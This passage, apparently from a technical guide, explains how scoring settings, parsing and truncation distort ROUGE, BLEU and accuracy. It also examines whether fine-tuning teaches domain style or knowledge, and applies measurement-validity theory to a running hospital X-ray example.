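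| This is not hateful | no label | hateful | not hateful |
| This isn't hateful | no label | hateful | hateful |

Accuracy is 33%, 0% or 67%, depending on the scoring rule. Strict rules favour fine-tuned models, because training on bare labels teaches a model to reply with a bare label. A general model that gives the correct answer in a sentence loses points.

How evaluators score unreadable replies can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a general model gives the right label for 156 of 200 hospital reports, a wrong label for 24 and no readable label for 20. Its accuracy is 78% if unreadable replies count as wrong and 87% if they are left out. A rival with 82% accuracy and no unreadable replies ranks higher only if the general model's unreadable replies count as wrong.

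Replies from model judges need parsing too. Ielanskyi and colleagues asked their judges to reply yes or no and counted an answer as correct if the word "yes" appeared anywhere in the reply. That worked because most replies were two or three tokens long. If a judge also explained its verdict, the same rule could count a rejection as an approval.

Outputs can be truncated during generation and again during scoring. A limit on output length hurts models that explain first and answer last, because it cuts off the label. Some ROUGE packages also truncate the text before scoring it. In Grusky's tests, cutting summaries to 75 bytes, about a dozen words, lowered ROUGE-1 recall by 28 points on the 100-point scale. A hospital that finds truncated outputs should raise the limit and run the models again. If it has to drop items, it should drop them for both models and report how many of each model's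 outputs were truncated.

### Software that gives different scores for the same text

Two teams can score identical outputs with the same metric, such as ROUGE-1 or BLEU, and get different numbers. Grusky measured this effect, in points on a 100-point scale, by scoring a very simple summariser under different settings. The summariser copies the first three sentences of a news article.

| Setting changed | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
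|---|---|---|
| Turn on stemming | +1.68 | +1.31 |
| Remove common words such as "the" | −2.21 | −0.99 |
| Weight recall above precision (β = 1.2) | +1.33 | +1.21 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +9.92 |
| Don't split the text into sentences | no effect | −11.17 |
| *Average gap between the top five models* | *0.50* | *0.53* |

Stemming removes word endings, so that "infections" matches "infection". Grusky suspects that about half of published ROUGE scores use it, yet only 5% of the papers list their settings. Stemming changes scores by more than the one-point gains researchers compete for. In *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing citations in scientific papers, replacing one common ROUGE package with another raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 3 points, mainly because the replacement stems by default.

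Some packages also contain errors. Grusky compared 17 packages with Lin's original program on about 13,000 summaries, and only one matched it throughout. A Microsoft package popular for image captions calculates a recall-weighted score, apparently because its programmers confused two settings. To show how much such errors and settings can distort scores, Grusky picked a faulty package and a favourable configuration, which raised the three-sentence summariser's ROUGE-1 from 40.3 to 73.9, compared with 47.8 for the best published model.

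For BLEU, the main cause of artefacts is tokenisation. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found that differences in tokenisation and other text preparation often change the score by much more than the gain reported for a new method. To address this, Post introduced sacreBLEU, a tool that prints its settings with each score. In *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), a study of programs that describe computer code, changing the tokenisation moved one example's score by more than 15 points on one version of BLEU and by nearly 40 on another.

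sacreBLEU's default settings can be wrong for a specialist notation. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) scores one output written in glosses, which are labels for signs such as "HAMBURG1*". BLEU is 25.6 with the default tokenisation and 10.2 without tokenisation. The default splits the asterisks from the labels, so the asterisks match even when the labels differ. It also splits text at every slash, so dosages such as "5mg/kg" could inflate scores on clinical text in the same way.

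A setting that shifts every model's score by the same amount does not change the ranking. The risk of an artificial reversal is greatest when a team compares its own score with a rival's published one. Settings can also affect models unequally within one team's table. Splitting text into sentences changes ROUGE-L only when the output or reference has several sentences, and removing common words helps a terse model less than a wordy one.

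### Checks, in order

The cheapest checks come first, since a fault in the scoring makes any significance test on the scores worthless.

1. Count each model's empty, truncated and unreadable outputs. Fix the output limit or the prompt and run the models again if there are more than a few.
2. Score every reference against itself. Any result below a perfect score reveals a fault, such as the rule that gives short answers 0.
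3. Read about 50 replies from each model next to the labels that the parser assigned to them.
4. Score all the models with the same package, version and settings, and publish the settings. Don't copy a rival's score from another paper.
5. Change one setting at a time: stemming, tokenisation, recall or precision in place of F1, a second set of references. If the order of the models changes, the reversal depends on that setting.
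6. Calculate accuracy and overlap on the same items.
7. Run McNemar's test on accuracy and a paired bootstrap on overlap. Both differences have to hold up, with a stricter threshold if there are many pairs of models.
8. If the claim concerns a correlation across many systems, repeat it without the outliers, since one very bad system can produce most of the correlation.
9. Read the outputs side by side for any reversal that is left.

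## Whether higher overlap after fine-tuning shows knowledge or style

Suppose the hospital's reversal holds up under all of these checks. The fine-tuned model labels X-ray reports no better than the original, but its summaries share many more words with the radiologists' summaries. It may have learned something about chest X-rays that the labelling test misses, or it may have learned how this department writes. The way fine-tuning works makes the second explanation likely but doesn't rule out the first.

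### What the training loss rewards

Fine-tuning on example answers minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a reference answer made of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid \text{question},\ w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

At each position, the model gets the question and the reference's words so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, measured in nats, depends on the probability of the token that comes next in the reference. A token with a probability of 1 adds 0 nats, and a token with a probability of 0.5 adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

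Training can lower the loss only by making the reference's words more probable. If the radiologist wrote "no evidence of pneumonia", any probability the model gives to "clear lungs" at that point raises the loss, because the probabilities at each position add up to 1. The marker that ends the answer normally counts as a token too, so the model also learns how long the answers should be.

Suppose one token in a 120-token answer states the verdict. If a model gives the right verdict a probability of 0.5, no better than a coin flip, that token adds 0.69/120, or about 0.006 nats, to the mean loss. If training lowers the loss on each of the other 119 tokens by 0.1 nats, for instance by raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.55, the mean loss falls by 0.099 nats, about 17 times as much as it could fall from getting every verdict right. The loss can therefore fall substantially while the verdicts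 stay at chance.

A model can also lower its loss on the verdict without any medical knowledge. If 90% of the reports are normal, a model that always gives "no pneumonia" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33 nats per verdict, less than half that of a coin flip.

The verdict still contributes to the loss, and its share grows during training. If the other 119 tokens each add 1 nat at the start and 0.02 nats once the model has learned the stock phrases, a verdict guessed at 50/50 goes from under 1% of the total loss to over 20%. But the model can reduce the verdict's loss by memorising the training cases, which doesn't help with new patients.

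Overlap scores give the verdict about as little weight as fine-tuning does. An output that matches a 120-token reference except for one wrong token in the middle has a ROUGE-1 of 0.99 and a BLEU-4 of 0.98. Because fine-tuning and overlap scores reward nearly the same thing, overlap should rise after fine-tuning whether or not the model knows more.

### Fourteen models that learned to write like vets

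Kim, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *PETQA*, provide the best evidence that this happens in practice. They collected questions about sick dogs and cats from a South Korean question-and-answer site, along with answers from verified veterinarians. They fine-tuned 14 open models on the vets' answers and tested them on 2,000 new text questions, for which the vets' answers averaged 120 tokens. The seven models that can also read images took a second test of 2,000 questions, each with a photo.

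Kim and colleagues used ROUGE-L, BERTScore and two model judges. To score factuality, Gemini 2.5 Flash split each model answer and the vet's answer into single facts, then calculated an F1 from how many facts in each text were supported by the other. GPT-4o rated each model answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 without seeing the vet's answer. The table shows averages over the models, calculated from the published scores.

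| | Text, before tuning | Text, after | Photos, before | Photos, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.281 | 0.348 | 0.228 | 0.284 |
| BERTScore | 0.734 | 0.773 | 0.717 | 0.739 |
| Factuality (0 to 1) | 0.507 | 0.491 | 0.470 | 0.400 |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 4.29 | 2.73 | 4.10 | 2.41 |

On the text questions, ROUGE-L and BERTScore rose for all 14 models, while factuality fell for 11 and helpfulness for all 14. On the photo questions, ROUGE-L rose for all seven models and BERTScore for six, while factuality fell for six and helpfulness for all seven. Only MedGemma-27B, a Google model built for medicine, gained factuality on both sets, by 0.015 on text and 0.034 on photos. Its text-only version lost 0.022, so prior medical training doesn't explain the difference.

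Ranking the models by ROUGE-L would have been misleading. Every tuned model had a higher ROUGE-L on the text questions than every untuned one, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smallest tuned model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a ROUGE-L of 0.336 and a factuality score of 0.451. GPT-4.1 had a lower ROUGE-L, 0.290, but a higher factuality score, 0.569.

Kim and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen answers that one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, gave to questions with photos. After tuning, its answers were shorter, more generic and more cautious. In one case, an owner sent X-rays of a dog that had had two seizures and asked whether they looked normal. The vet replied that the dog's condition appeared normal but recommended an MRI. The untuned model also found no clear abnormality and recommended an MRI. The tuned model sounded like a vet but didn't answer the question. It wrote that X-rays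 have limited value for diagnosing a disk problem and that the dog must keep still while they are taken.

Both quality scores come from model judges, and neither matched human scores closely. The correlation was 0.41 for factuality and 0.23 for helpfulness. A drop of about 1.5 points in every model is unlikely to be noise, but it could be bias. Some judges score longer answers higher, which would lower the tuned models' scores just because their answers are shorter. Having GPT-4o rate the vets' own answers would help check this. If those also averaged below 3, much of the drop in helpfulness would reflect the vets' style.

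The fall in factuality is harder to explain that way. Before tuning, most models' answers contained many statements that the vet's answer didn't support, so shorter answers should have raised the score unless the models dropped correct facts too. On text questions, though, the average fall was only 0.016. The safest reading is that the tuned models moved much closer to the vets' wording without becoming more factually accurate. An expert who checked 100 of the vets' own answers found 85 medically correct.

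Retrieval tended to have the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues gave 18 models, including four commercial ones, passages from a veterinary reference book. On text questions, factuality rose for 12 of the 18 and ROUGE-L fell for 12. On photo questions, factuality and helpfulness each rose for 8 of 11 models, and ROUGE-L fell for 8. These results are consistent with the passages supplying facts but not the vets' phrasing. But the changes were small, and no model gained more than about 0.02 in factuality. Helpfulness on text questions fell for 10 of the 18.

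### Specialised models in medicine, finance and astronomy

The vets who wrote the training answers in the pet study also wrote the reference answers, so a tuned model could score well just by picking up their writing habits. Models that other teams have specialised for a whole field don't have this advantage on a new test, and their results are more mixed.

In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, scoring the answers on factual content instead of wording. One model split each answer into single statements, and another checked which statements agreed with the reference. The second model's verdicts matched human majority verdicts with an F1 of 84%. The table compares Qwen-2.5-7B with two models derived from it, HuatuoGPT for medicine and Fin-R1 for finance. The scores are factual F1, out of 100, on questions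 asked without any preceding conversation.

| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (HuatuoGPT) | 29.6 | 34.5 |
| All other questions (HuatuoGPT) | 16.6 | 18.0 |
| Finance questions (Fin-R1) | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| All other questions (Fin-R1) | 21.9 | 22.5 |

HuatuoGPT seems to have gained medical knowledge, or at least the ability to state it, but Fin-R1 did slightly worse in its own field. Retrieval made a much bigger difference, raising the untuned Qwen model's score over all questions from 19.9 to 40.8. That result overstates the benefit of retrieval, because the search collection consisted of the reference documents for the test questions.

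A fact-based F1 can penalise a long answer much as ROUGE precision does. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, covered slightly more of the reference facts than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 (51.6% against 49.0%). Its F1 was lower, at 21.6 against 24.3, because only 17.6% of its statements had support in the reference. Just 4.5% contradicted the reference, so most of the unsupported statements were things the reference didn't mention.

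In astronomy, specialised training improved correctness while overlap fell slightly. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, gave 14 models free-response problems from a US astronomy olympiad. GPT-5, as the judge, gave each answer 1 point if it was correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 otherwise. These are some of the results on the 204 problems without images:

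| | Judged correctness | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.681 | 0.191 | 0.012 |
| AstroSage 70B (specialised) | 0.333 | 0.197 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.260 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.120 | 0.176 | 0.021 |
| AstroSage 8B (specialised) | 0.101 | 0.128 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.131 | 0.019 |

AstroSage 70B beat the general Llama model of the same size on correctness, though its ROUGE-L and BLEU were a little lower. It gave 15 more correct answers out of 204, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The 8B comparison is less clear because AstroSage 8B easily beat Llama 3.1 8B but lost to Llama 3 8B Instruct. Llama 3.1 8B also did worse than a 1B Llama model trained to follow instructions, so it may be a version without that training. If so, part of AstroSage 8B's lead over it may come from following instructions better.

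Across the models, the correlation with judged correctness was 0.68 for ROUGE-L, −0.11 for BERTScore and −0.60 for BLEU. Measuring AstroSage's progress by overlap would have missed its gain in correctness, and choosing among the models by BLEU would have tended to favour the weaker ones. Lama and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't a test of domain training itself, because the specialised models don't build on the strongest current general models.

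### When fine-tuning adds facts

Fine-tuning can also teach a model new facts, as the multiple-choice gains in the electrocardiography study suggest. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) examined when this happens, using Google's Gemini 1.5 models.

Zhao and colleagues began with two extreme cases. In the first, they fine-tuned a separate model on each of ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic or melancholic, using 500 to 700 short chats per tone. Another model then matched ten replies to the ten tones with 96.3% accuracy. In the second, they trained models on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather events that took place after the models' original training data ended. The models answered only 11% of exam questions about those events correctly, even though they had been trained until the loss stopped falling. Fitting the text closely was therefore not enough for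 the models to answer questions about its facts reliably.

The two cases differ in several ways besides style and knowledge. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone amounts to about 5 bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts. The training and test formats also matched for tone but not for facts. To separate these factors, they ran nearly 4,000 experiments, varying the number and type of facts and the formats of the training data and the test.

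Models learned facts much better from question-and-answer pairs than from articles, even when the test was to fill in a blank in an article. They learned facts involving numbers less well than other facts, and accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000. Even when a model could answer a direct question about a fact, it often failed to use that fact in a longer chain of reasoning. Facts about real things were no harder to learn than facts about a character that the model was meant to play. Zhao and colleagues conclude that there is no fundamental difference between teaching style and teaching knowledge. In practice, though, a domain's style is usually easier to teach, because it is a small amount of information that every training example repeats.

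Tuning can also raise overlap and accuracy together. In *EmbGen*, Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues (2026) compared ways of turning documents into questions and answers for training. They tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the questions and answers from each method and had GPT-5 judge its answers to new questions. An answer passed only if its facts were right and it left out nothing essential. With their own method, the pass rate on questions about 20 encyclopedia articles rose from 0.8% to 28.8%, and ROUGE-L rose from 0.039 to 0.114.

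Results on a second set of articles, about European cities, show how little the overlap gain says about the accuracy gain. The table gives the results with 5 million tokens of training data:

| | ROUGE-L | Answers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.146 | 4.2% |
| Knowledge-Instruct | 0.257 | 7.9% |
| EmbGen | 0.242 | 26.6% |
| InstructLab | 0.309 | 26.6% |

Knowledge-Instruct and EmbGen raised ROUGE-L by similar amounts, but EmbGen's pass rate was more than three times as high. Lenin and colleagues point out that Knowledge-Instruct rewrites facts from one document at a time, while their test questions often require facts from several passages. EmbGen's figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of six configurations, selected by this same pass rate. InstructLab reached the same pass rate without this selection.

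### Training on facts with the wording held still

If tuning on references mostly teaches their style, tuning for accuracy should be able to lower overlap. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, found this with models that write one-sentence summaries. For each article, a model wrote two summaries that differed by only a few words. Ye and colleagues scored both with two automatic measures of factual consistency and kept the pair only if both measures scored the same summary higher. They then trained the model to make that summary more probable.

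The two summaries in each pair were nearly identical in wording, so there was little style for the model to learn from them. On a set of BBC news articles, BART, an older summarisation model, rose from 61.9 to 86.6 out of 100 on AlignScore, which measures whether the article supports the summary. Its ROUGE-L fell from 36.4 to 33.9. AlignScore rose and ROUGE-L fell in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. When the two summaries in each pair differed a lot in wording, BART's AlignScore reached only 72.0. That fits the idea that differences in style distract from differences in fact, although those pairs may also have been too easy, because one summary was usually much worse.

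The scores before this training follow the same pattern as those in the pet study. BART, which had already trained on the reference summaries, had a ROUGE-L of 36.4 and an AlignScore of 61.9. Llama 3.2, which had not, had a ROUGE-L of 19.2 and an AlignScore of 86.1. Llama is also newer and larger, so training on the references may not be the only reason for the difference. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that some of the human-written references contain claims that the article doesn't support. A model that learns to imitate these references may learn to add such claims.

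Their method also has a drawback. ChatGPT chose the starting models' summaries over the newly trained models' in seven of the eight combinations. The new summaries were more abstract and left out details, and part of their lower risk of error comes from including less information.

### When the house style is the goal

Sometimes style is what the hospital wants from fine-tuning. If the original model reads X-ray reports correctly but writes like a chatbot, a radiologist has to rewrite every summary. A tuned model that makes no more errors and uses the department's phrases saves the radiologist that work, so its higher ROUGE-L reflects a real improvement. Similarly, vets who answer dozens of questions a day may prefer short, cautious replies to the long ones that GPT-4o rated as helpful.

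That case holds only if the facts are at least as good as before, which overlap can't show. In the pet study, a vet might have liked the tone of the reply about the dog with seizures but still had to answer the owner's question themselves.

### Controls that separate style from knowledge

The hospital can test its own model with a few extra runs. The table shows what each should reveal.

| Control | If tuning taught only style | If tuning taught knowledge |
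|---|---|---|
| Put five of the department's summaries in the original model's prompt | The original nearly catches up on overlap | The original still makes more errors |
| Score against paraphrased references | Most of the overlap lead disappears | Some of the lead may remain |
| Compare outputs of similar length | Most of the overlap lead may disappear | The tuned model still gets more facts right |
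| Ask about the same facts in a form with one right answer | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy rises |
| Reword the questions | Any gain on the old wording disappears | The gain remains |

Putting examples in the prompt takes little effort, so it makes sense to try that before fine-tuning. In the peer-review study, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.01 higher on ROUGE-1 than the same model with worked examples in its prompt, but its ratings improved much more. The examples had already taught the model nearly all the style that ROUGE-1 could measure, and fine-tuning added something other than style.

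The X-ray sentences from the first section show the effect of paraphrased references. Suppose the tuned model writes the first radiologist's sentence word for word, and the original model writes output B, which is also correct. Against the first radiologist's reference, the tuned model has a ROUGE-1 F1 score of 1.00 and the original has 0.13. Against the second radiologist's, the tuned model has 0.29 and the original has 0.62. The tuned model's lead reflects phrasing, because it reverses when another radiologist writes the reference. Freitag and colleagues used paraphrased translations on the same principle, but they compared translation systems rather than a model before and after tuning.

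Matching length takes more care. Truncating the longer output could remove its verdict. A length limit in the prompt may not be enough either. Kim and colleagues told every model to write at most five sentences, and the tuned model they examined still wrote shorter answers than before tuning. It is safer to score only the items whose two outputs differ in length by less than, say, 10%, and to check that enough items remain and that they aren't all easy.

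The last two controls need questions that have checkable answers and don't repeat the training examples. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tested each fact in six forms, including direct questions, questions to a character, gaps in an article and reasoning problems. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five when the prompt contained the fact. A hospital can similarly put the radiologist's findings in the prompt and drop any question that the original model still gets wrong. If the tuned model then fails one of the remaining questions without the findings, the cause is more likely to be missing knowledge than a badly worded question.

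## What each score can validly be taken to show

Suppose the hospital's reversal survives all the checks and controls so far, with the fine-tuned model scoring higher on ROUGE-L and the original model labeling slightly more reports correctly. Both scores may be right, because they measure different things. The mistake may lie in what someone concludes from them. A high ROUGE-L can be good evidence that a model uses the department's phrases but poor evidence that its summaries are true.

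In measurement theory, which grew out of educational and psychological testing, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, the psychologists who coined the term "construct validity", wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, ROUGE can be valid only as evidence for a stated claim, not in general.

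Reliability is separate from validity. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang et al., 2023) applies measurement theory to text-generation metrics and distinguishes random error, which averages out over more items or raters, from systematic error, which pushes a score the same way every time. When overlap scores mark down long answers, that is a systematic error if the scores are used to support a claim about correctness, but not if the claim is about brevity.

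### Starting from the claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a procedure for AI evaluation. An evaluator states the claim and decides whether it concerns a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something one can observe directly, such as how often a model labels this hospital's X-ray reports correctly. A construct is an abstract quality that one can only infer, such as understanding chest X-rays.

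The further a claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs. If the hospital measures labelling accuracy and claims only that, it has to show that the test reports cover the relevant cases and that the result would hold on the wards. If it takes labelling accuracy as a sign that the model's written summaries contain fewer mistakes, it also has to show that labelling accuracy predicts summary accuracy. If it claims that the model understands chest X-rays, it has to show that the test measures understanding rather than, for example, familiarity with stock phrases.

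Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as an example. A high score is fair evidence that a model can answer such questions, but much weaker evidence that it can reason in general. They don't reject the test, since a score may support a narrow claim even when it can't support a broad one.

*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* has a useful template for wording claims as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. "The share of correct pneumonia labels in this year's adult chest X-ray reports" fits the template. "The fine-tuned model is better" doesn't, because it leaves out the quality being measured and the cases it applies to.

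### Three accounts of construct validity

Claims about constructs are harder to validate because nobody can observe a model's medical knowledge directly and compare it with a test score. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what makes a test of a construct valid.

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observable tasks, which they called a nomological network. A test is valid if its scores correlate with other scores as the network predicts. Knowledge of chest X-rays should correlate with correct labels, locations and answers to questions about a scan, and should have little to do with the length of a summary. A score that tracked length and not correct locations would not fit what the network predicts for a measure of that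 knowledge.

Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, looked instead at the argument that leads from a score to its use. For the hospital, the argument might be that a model with 82% accuracy on 200 test reports will be about as accurate on next month's reports, and that using it will lead to fewer wrong labels in patients' records. Each step needs its own support, and Messick also took into account the consequences of using the test.

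In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter standard for validity. The quality being measured must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in the scores.

Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, and research into models' internal mechanisms has mostly explained narrow behaviours. The argument from score to use avoids that problem but offers little help in working out what the quality being measured is. Borsboom objects to the network account that correlations are never enough to establish validity. Freiesleben answers that a real cause, if one exists, should produce the correlations, so they are at least a necessary condition.

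Freiesleben writes about broad abilities, such as reasoning, that people define differently. In a narrow domain, the accounts can complement each other. For example, the causal account suggests an easy experiment of changing one thing about a summary and seeing how far the score moves. The two X-ray outputs in the first section are an experiment of this kind. ROUGE-1 barely fell when the sentence lost its "no" and became false, but it fell close to 0 when the wording changed and the sentence stayed true.

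### Four kinds of evidence

Theorists sort the evidence for a claim into several kinds. The table gives the four that matter most here, with examples from the hospital.

| Evidence | Question | Labelling task | Writing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover what the claim covers? | The test includes children and rare infections, not only routine adult cases | The references mention side and severity, so leaving them out costs points |
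| Criterion | Does the score match a trusted standard or predict an outcome? | The labels match the diagnosis after a follow-up scan | Radiologists spend less time correcting high-scoring summaries |
| Convergent | Do different measures of the same quality agree? | A keyword rule and a radiologist extract the same labels | Two radiologists and a model judge find the same errors |
| Discriminant | Is the score independent of other qualities? | Accuracy doesn't depend on how neatly a model formats its reply | Correctness ratings don't rise with length alone |

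Evidence that a metric agrees with human judgement in one domain doesn't transfer well to others. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, cite a test of metrics that check a summary against its source text. The metrics' correlations with human judgements were 0.45 to 0.59 on news and −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text. A hospital that picks a metric because it did well on news has almost no evidence about how that metric will do on X-ray reports.

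Convergent evidence is weak when the measures that agree share a flaw. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) warns that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Its example is software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The software's scores would probably agree with those of other programs that also count arrests as crimes, and this agreement would hide that some arrests are mistaken and some crimes never lead to an arrest. Similarly, agreement between BLEU, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L adds little evidence of validity, because all three measure word overlap with the same reference.

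Discriminant evidence can show that a measure is a poor proxy for its target. Some US programs that selected patients for extra care used predicted treatment cost as a measure of need. In one program, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, which was surprising given the large racial differences in health in the US. Black patients had less access to care, so their treatment cost less than that of white patients with the same needs. Jacobs and Wallach use this case to show how a convenient measure can pick up something besides its target. Overlap has the same weakness when used to measure correctness, because it also depends on phrasing.

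Xiao and colleagues looked for convergent and discriminant evidence in a set of 1,700 news summaries by 17 models. Three experts had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. If coherence and relevance are separate qualities, two experts' coherence ratings should agree much more closely than one expert's ratings of coherence and relevance do. Kendall's tau was 0.69 to 0.81 between experts on coherence, only slightly higher than the 0.65 to 0.71 between the same expert's ratings of the two qualities. The coherence and relevance ratings may therefore partly measure the same quality.

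Model judges had a similar problem. Xiao and colleagues prompted G-Eval, a judge built on GPT-4, to rate coherence. Its scores had a tau of 0.65 with expert ratings of coherence, but 0.75 with expert ratings of fluency and of relevance. With 17 models, a gap of 0.10 comes to only about seven of the 136 pairs of models, so it doesn't prove that the judge measures fluency better than coherence. But the results give no sign that the judge tells these qualities apart, and labeling its score "coherence" doesn't show that it does.

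### Putting numbers on construct validity

Factor analysis puts the same ideas into an equation. It treats a model's score on test i as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that test:

$$x_i = \sum_j L_{ij} f_j + e_i$$

Here f_j is the model's level of ability j, and the loading L_ij is how strongly test i depends on that ability. Two tests of the same ability should both have high loadings on it (convergent evidence), while a test of something else should have a low loading (discriminant evidence).

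Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted such equations to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. In the simplest version, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Most of what the tasks had in common was therefore general ability, which partly reflects model size.

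Kearns's preferred version lets model size influence the abilities and rescales the scores to fit an S-shaped curve. It spreads the shared variation over three main factors (41%, 36% and 14%). Rescaling without the size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the split probably comes mostly from the rescaling. All three factors still rose with model size. The preferred version also predicted scores on a held-out task somewhat better than a rival method did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

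If a paper compares models of very different sizes, such as ten models from 1 billion to 400 billion parameters, ROUGE-L and accuracy may rise together only because bigger models tend to do better at everything. That correlation wouldn't show that a higher ROUGE-L score indicates higher accuracy when the models are the same size, as when comparing one model before and after fine-tuning.

### How often benchmark designers argue for validity

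In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well published benchmarks handle these questions. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. Each paper had one reviewer, who answered a fixed list of questions about the quality it measured, its tasks, its scoring and its claims.

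| Practice | Share of 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define the quality they measure | 78.2% |
| Use exact match for at least some scoring | 81.3% |
| Use human ratings for at least some scoring | 13.0% |
| Present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Report uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Fewer than a tenth of the reviewed papers used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, the average kappa was 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside these conferences.

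Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the quality.
2. Measure that quality and nothing else, which includes checking any program that parses the answers.
3. Choose test items that represent the task.
4. State the limits of any reused data.
5. Check whether models saw the test items in training.
6. Compare models with statistical tests.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Explain why the test measures the quality.

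They apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judge the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, but they want a clearer argument before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning.

### Four claims about the hospital's model

The hospital might want to make any of these four claims about its fine-tuned model.

| Claim | Score that supports it | Scores that don't | Further evidence |
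|---|---|---|---|
| It writes in the house style | BLEU or ROUGE against the department's own summaries | Label accuracy | Overlap with another hospital's summaries; a blind test with the department's radiologists |
| It picks the right label | Accuracy and macro-F1 | BLEU and ROUGE | Newer reports, other patient groups, a second person's labels |
| Its explanation is correct | Experts' error counts | BLEU, ROUGE and label accuracy | A written definition of "correct"; a check of how well the experts agree |
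| Experts can rely on it | None on its own | Any score of the model's output alone | A trial in which radiologists work with and without the model |

Overlap supports the claim about style, but it also rises when two summaries share facts. The hospital therefore still needs the control with a second set of references, in this case from another hospital. A classifier trained to distinguish the department's summaries from other people's would measure style more directly, as one did for the Italian newspaper headlines.

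Accuracy directly measures whether the model labels reports correctly, so the remaining questions are how well the test covers the task and how good its labels are. An answer counts as correct when it agrees with whoever labelled the report. If the radiologist missed a pneumonia and the label came from that report, the model gets a point for repeating the mistake. The score shows that the model reads reports accurately, but it doesn't measure how well the model diagnoses patients.

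The claim about explanations has to be defined before it can be scored. Dai and colleagues point out that studies use the same word for slightly different qualities. One benchmark measures whether a summary's facts match the source and whether it makes anything up. Another leaves out personal and social statements. The same summary can therefore be judged differently depending on the definition. For example, a model might add that pneumonia often follows influenza, which is true but isn't in the radiologist's report. The hospital has to decide whether that counts as an error before two radiologists can count errors consistently.

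Whether experts can rely on the model depends on the experts as well as the model. Dai and colleagues use an old distinction between intrinsic evaluation, which judges a summary by itself, and extrinsic evaluation, which measures its effect on someone's work. They find that most, if not all, recent collections for testing summary metrics cover only intrinsic evaluation. The trial of the stop-smoking letters was extrinsic because it counted how many smokers quit.

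Suppose one model makes errors in 10 of 100 draft summaries, and the radiologists catch 9 of them. Another makes errors in only 6, but they read like the department's own sentences, and the radiologists catch 3. The second model makes fewer errors but leaves three in patients' records instead of one. The hospital could test for this by randomly assigning cases to radiologists with or without a draft, then comparing the errors that remain after sign-off and the time the radiologists take.

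### When the hospital has to choose one model

A practical objection is that this theory doesn't rank the models. A department head who must choose one by Friday gets four claims and a list of missing evidence.

A score can guide a decision even without a settled theory of what it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues take this idea from the educational researchers Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who judge a test partly by how useful it is for its purpose. If ROUGE-L reliably predicted how long radiologists spend correcting drafts, the hospital could use it to choose the model that saves more time, even if no one had settled what ROUGE-L measures.

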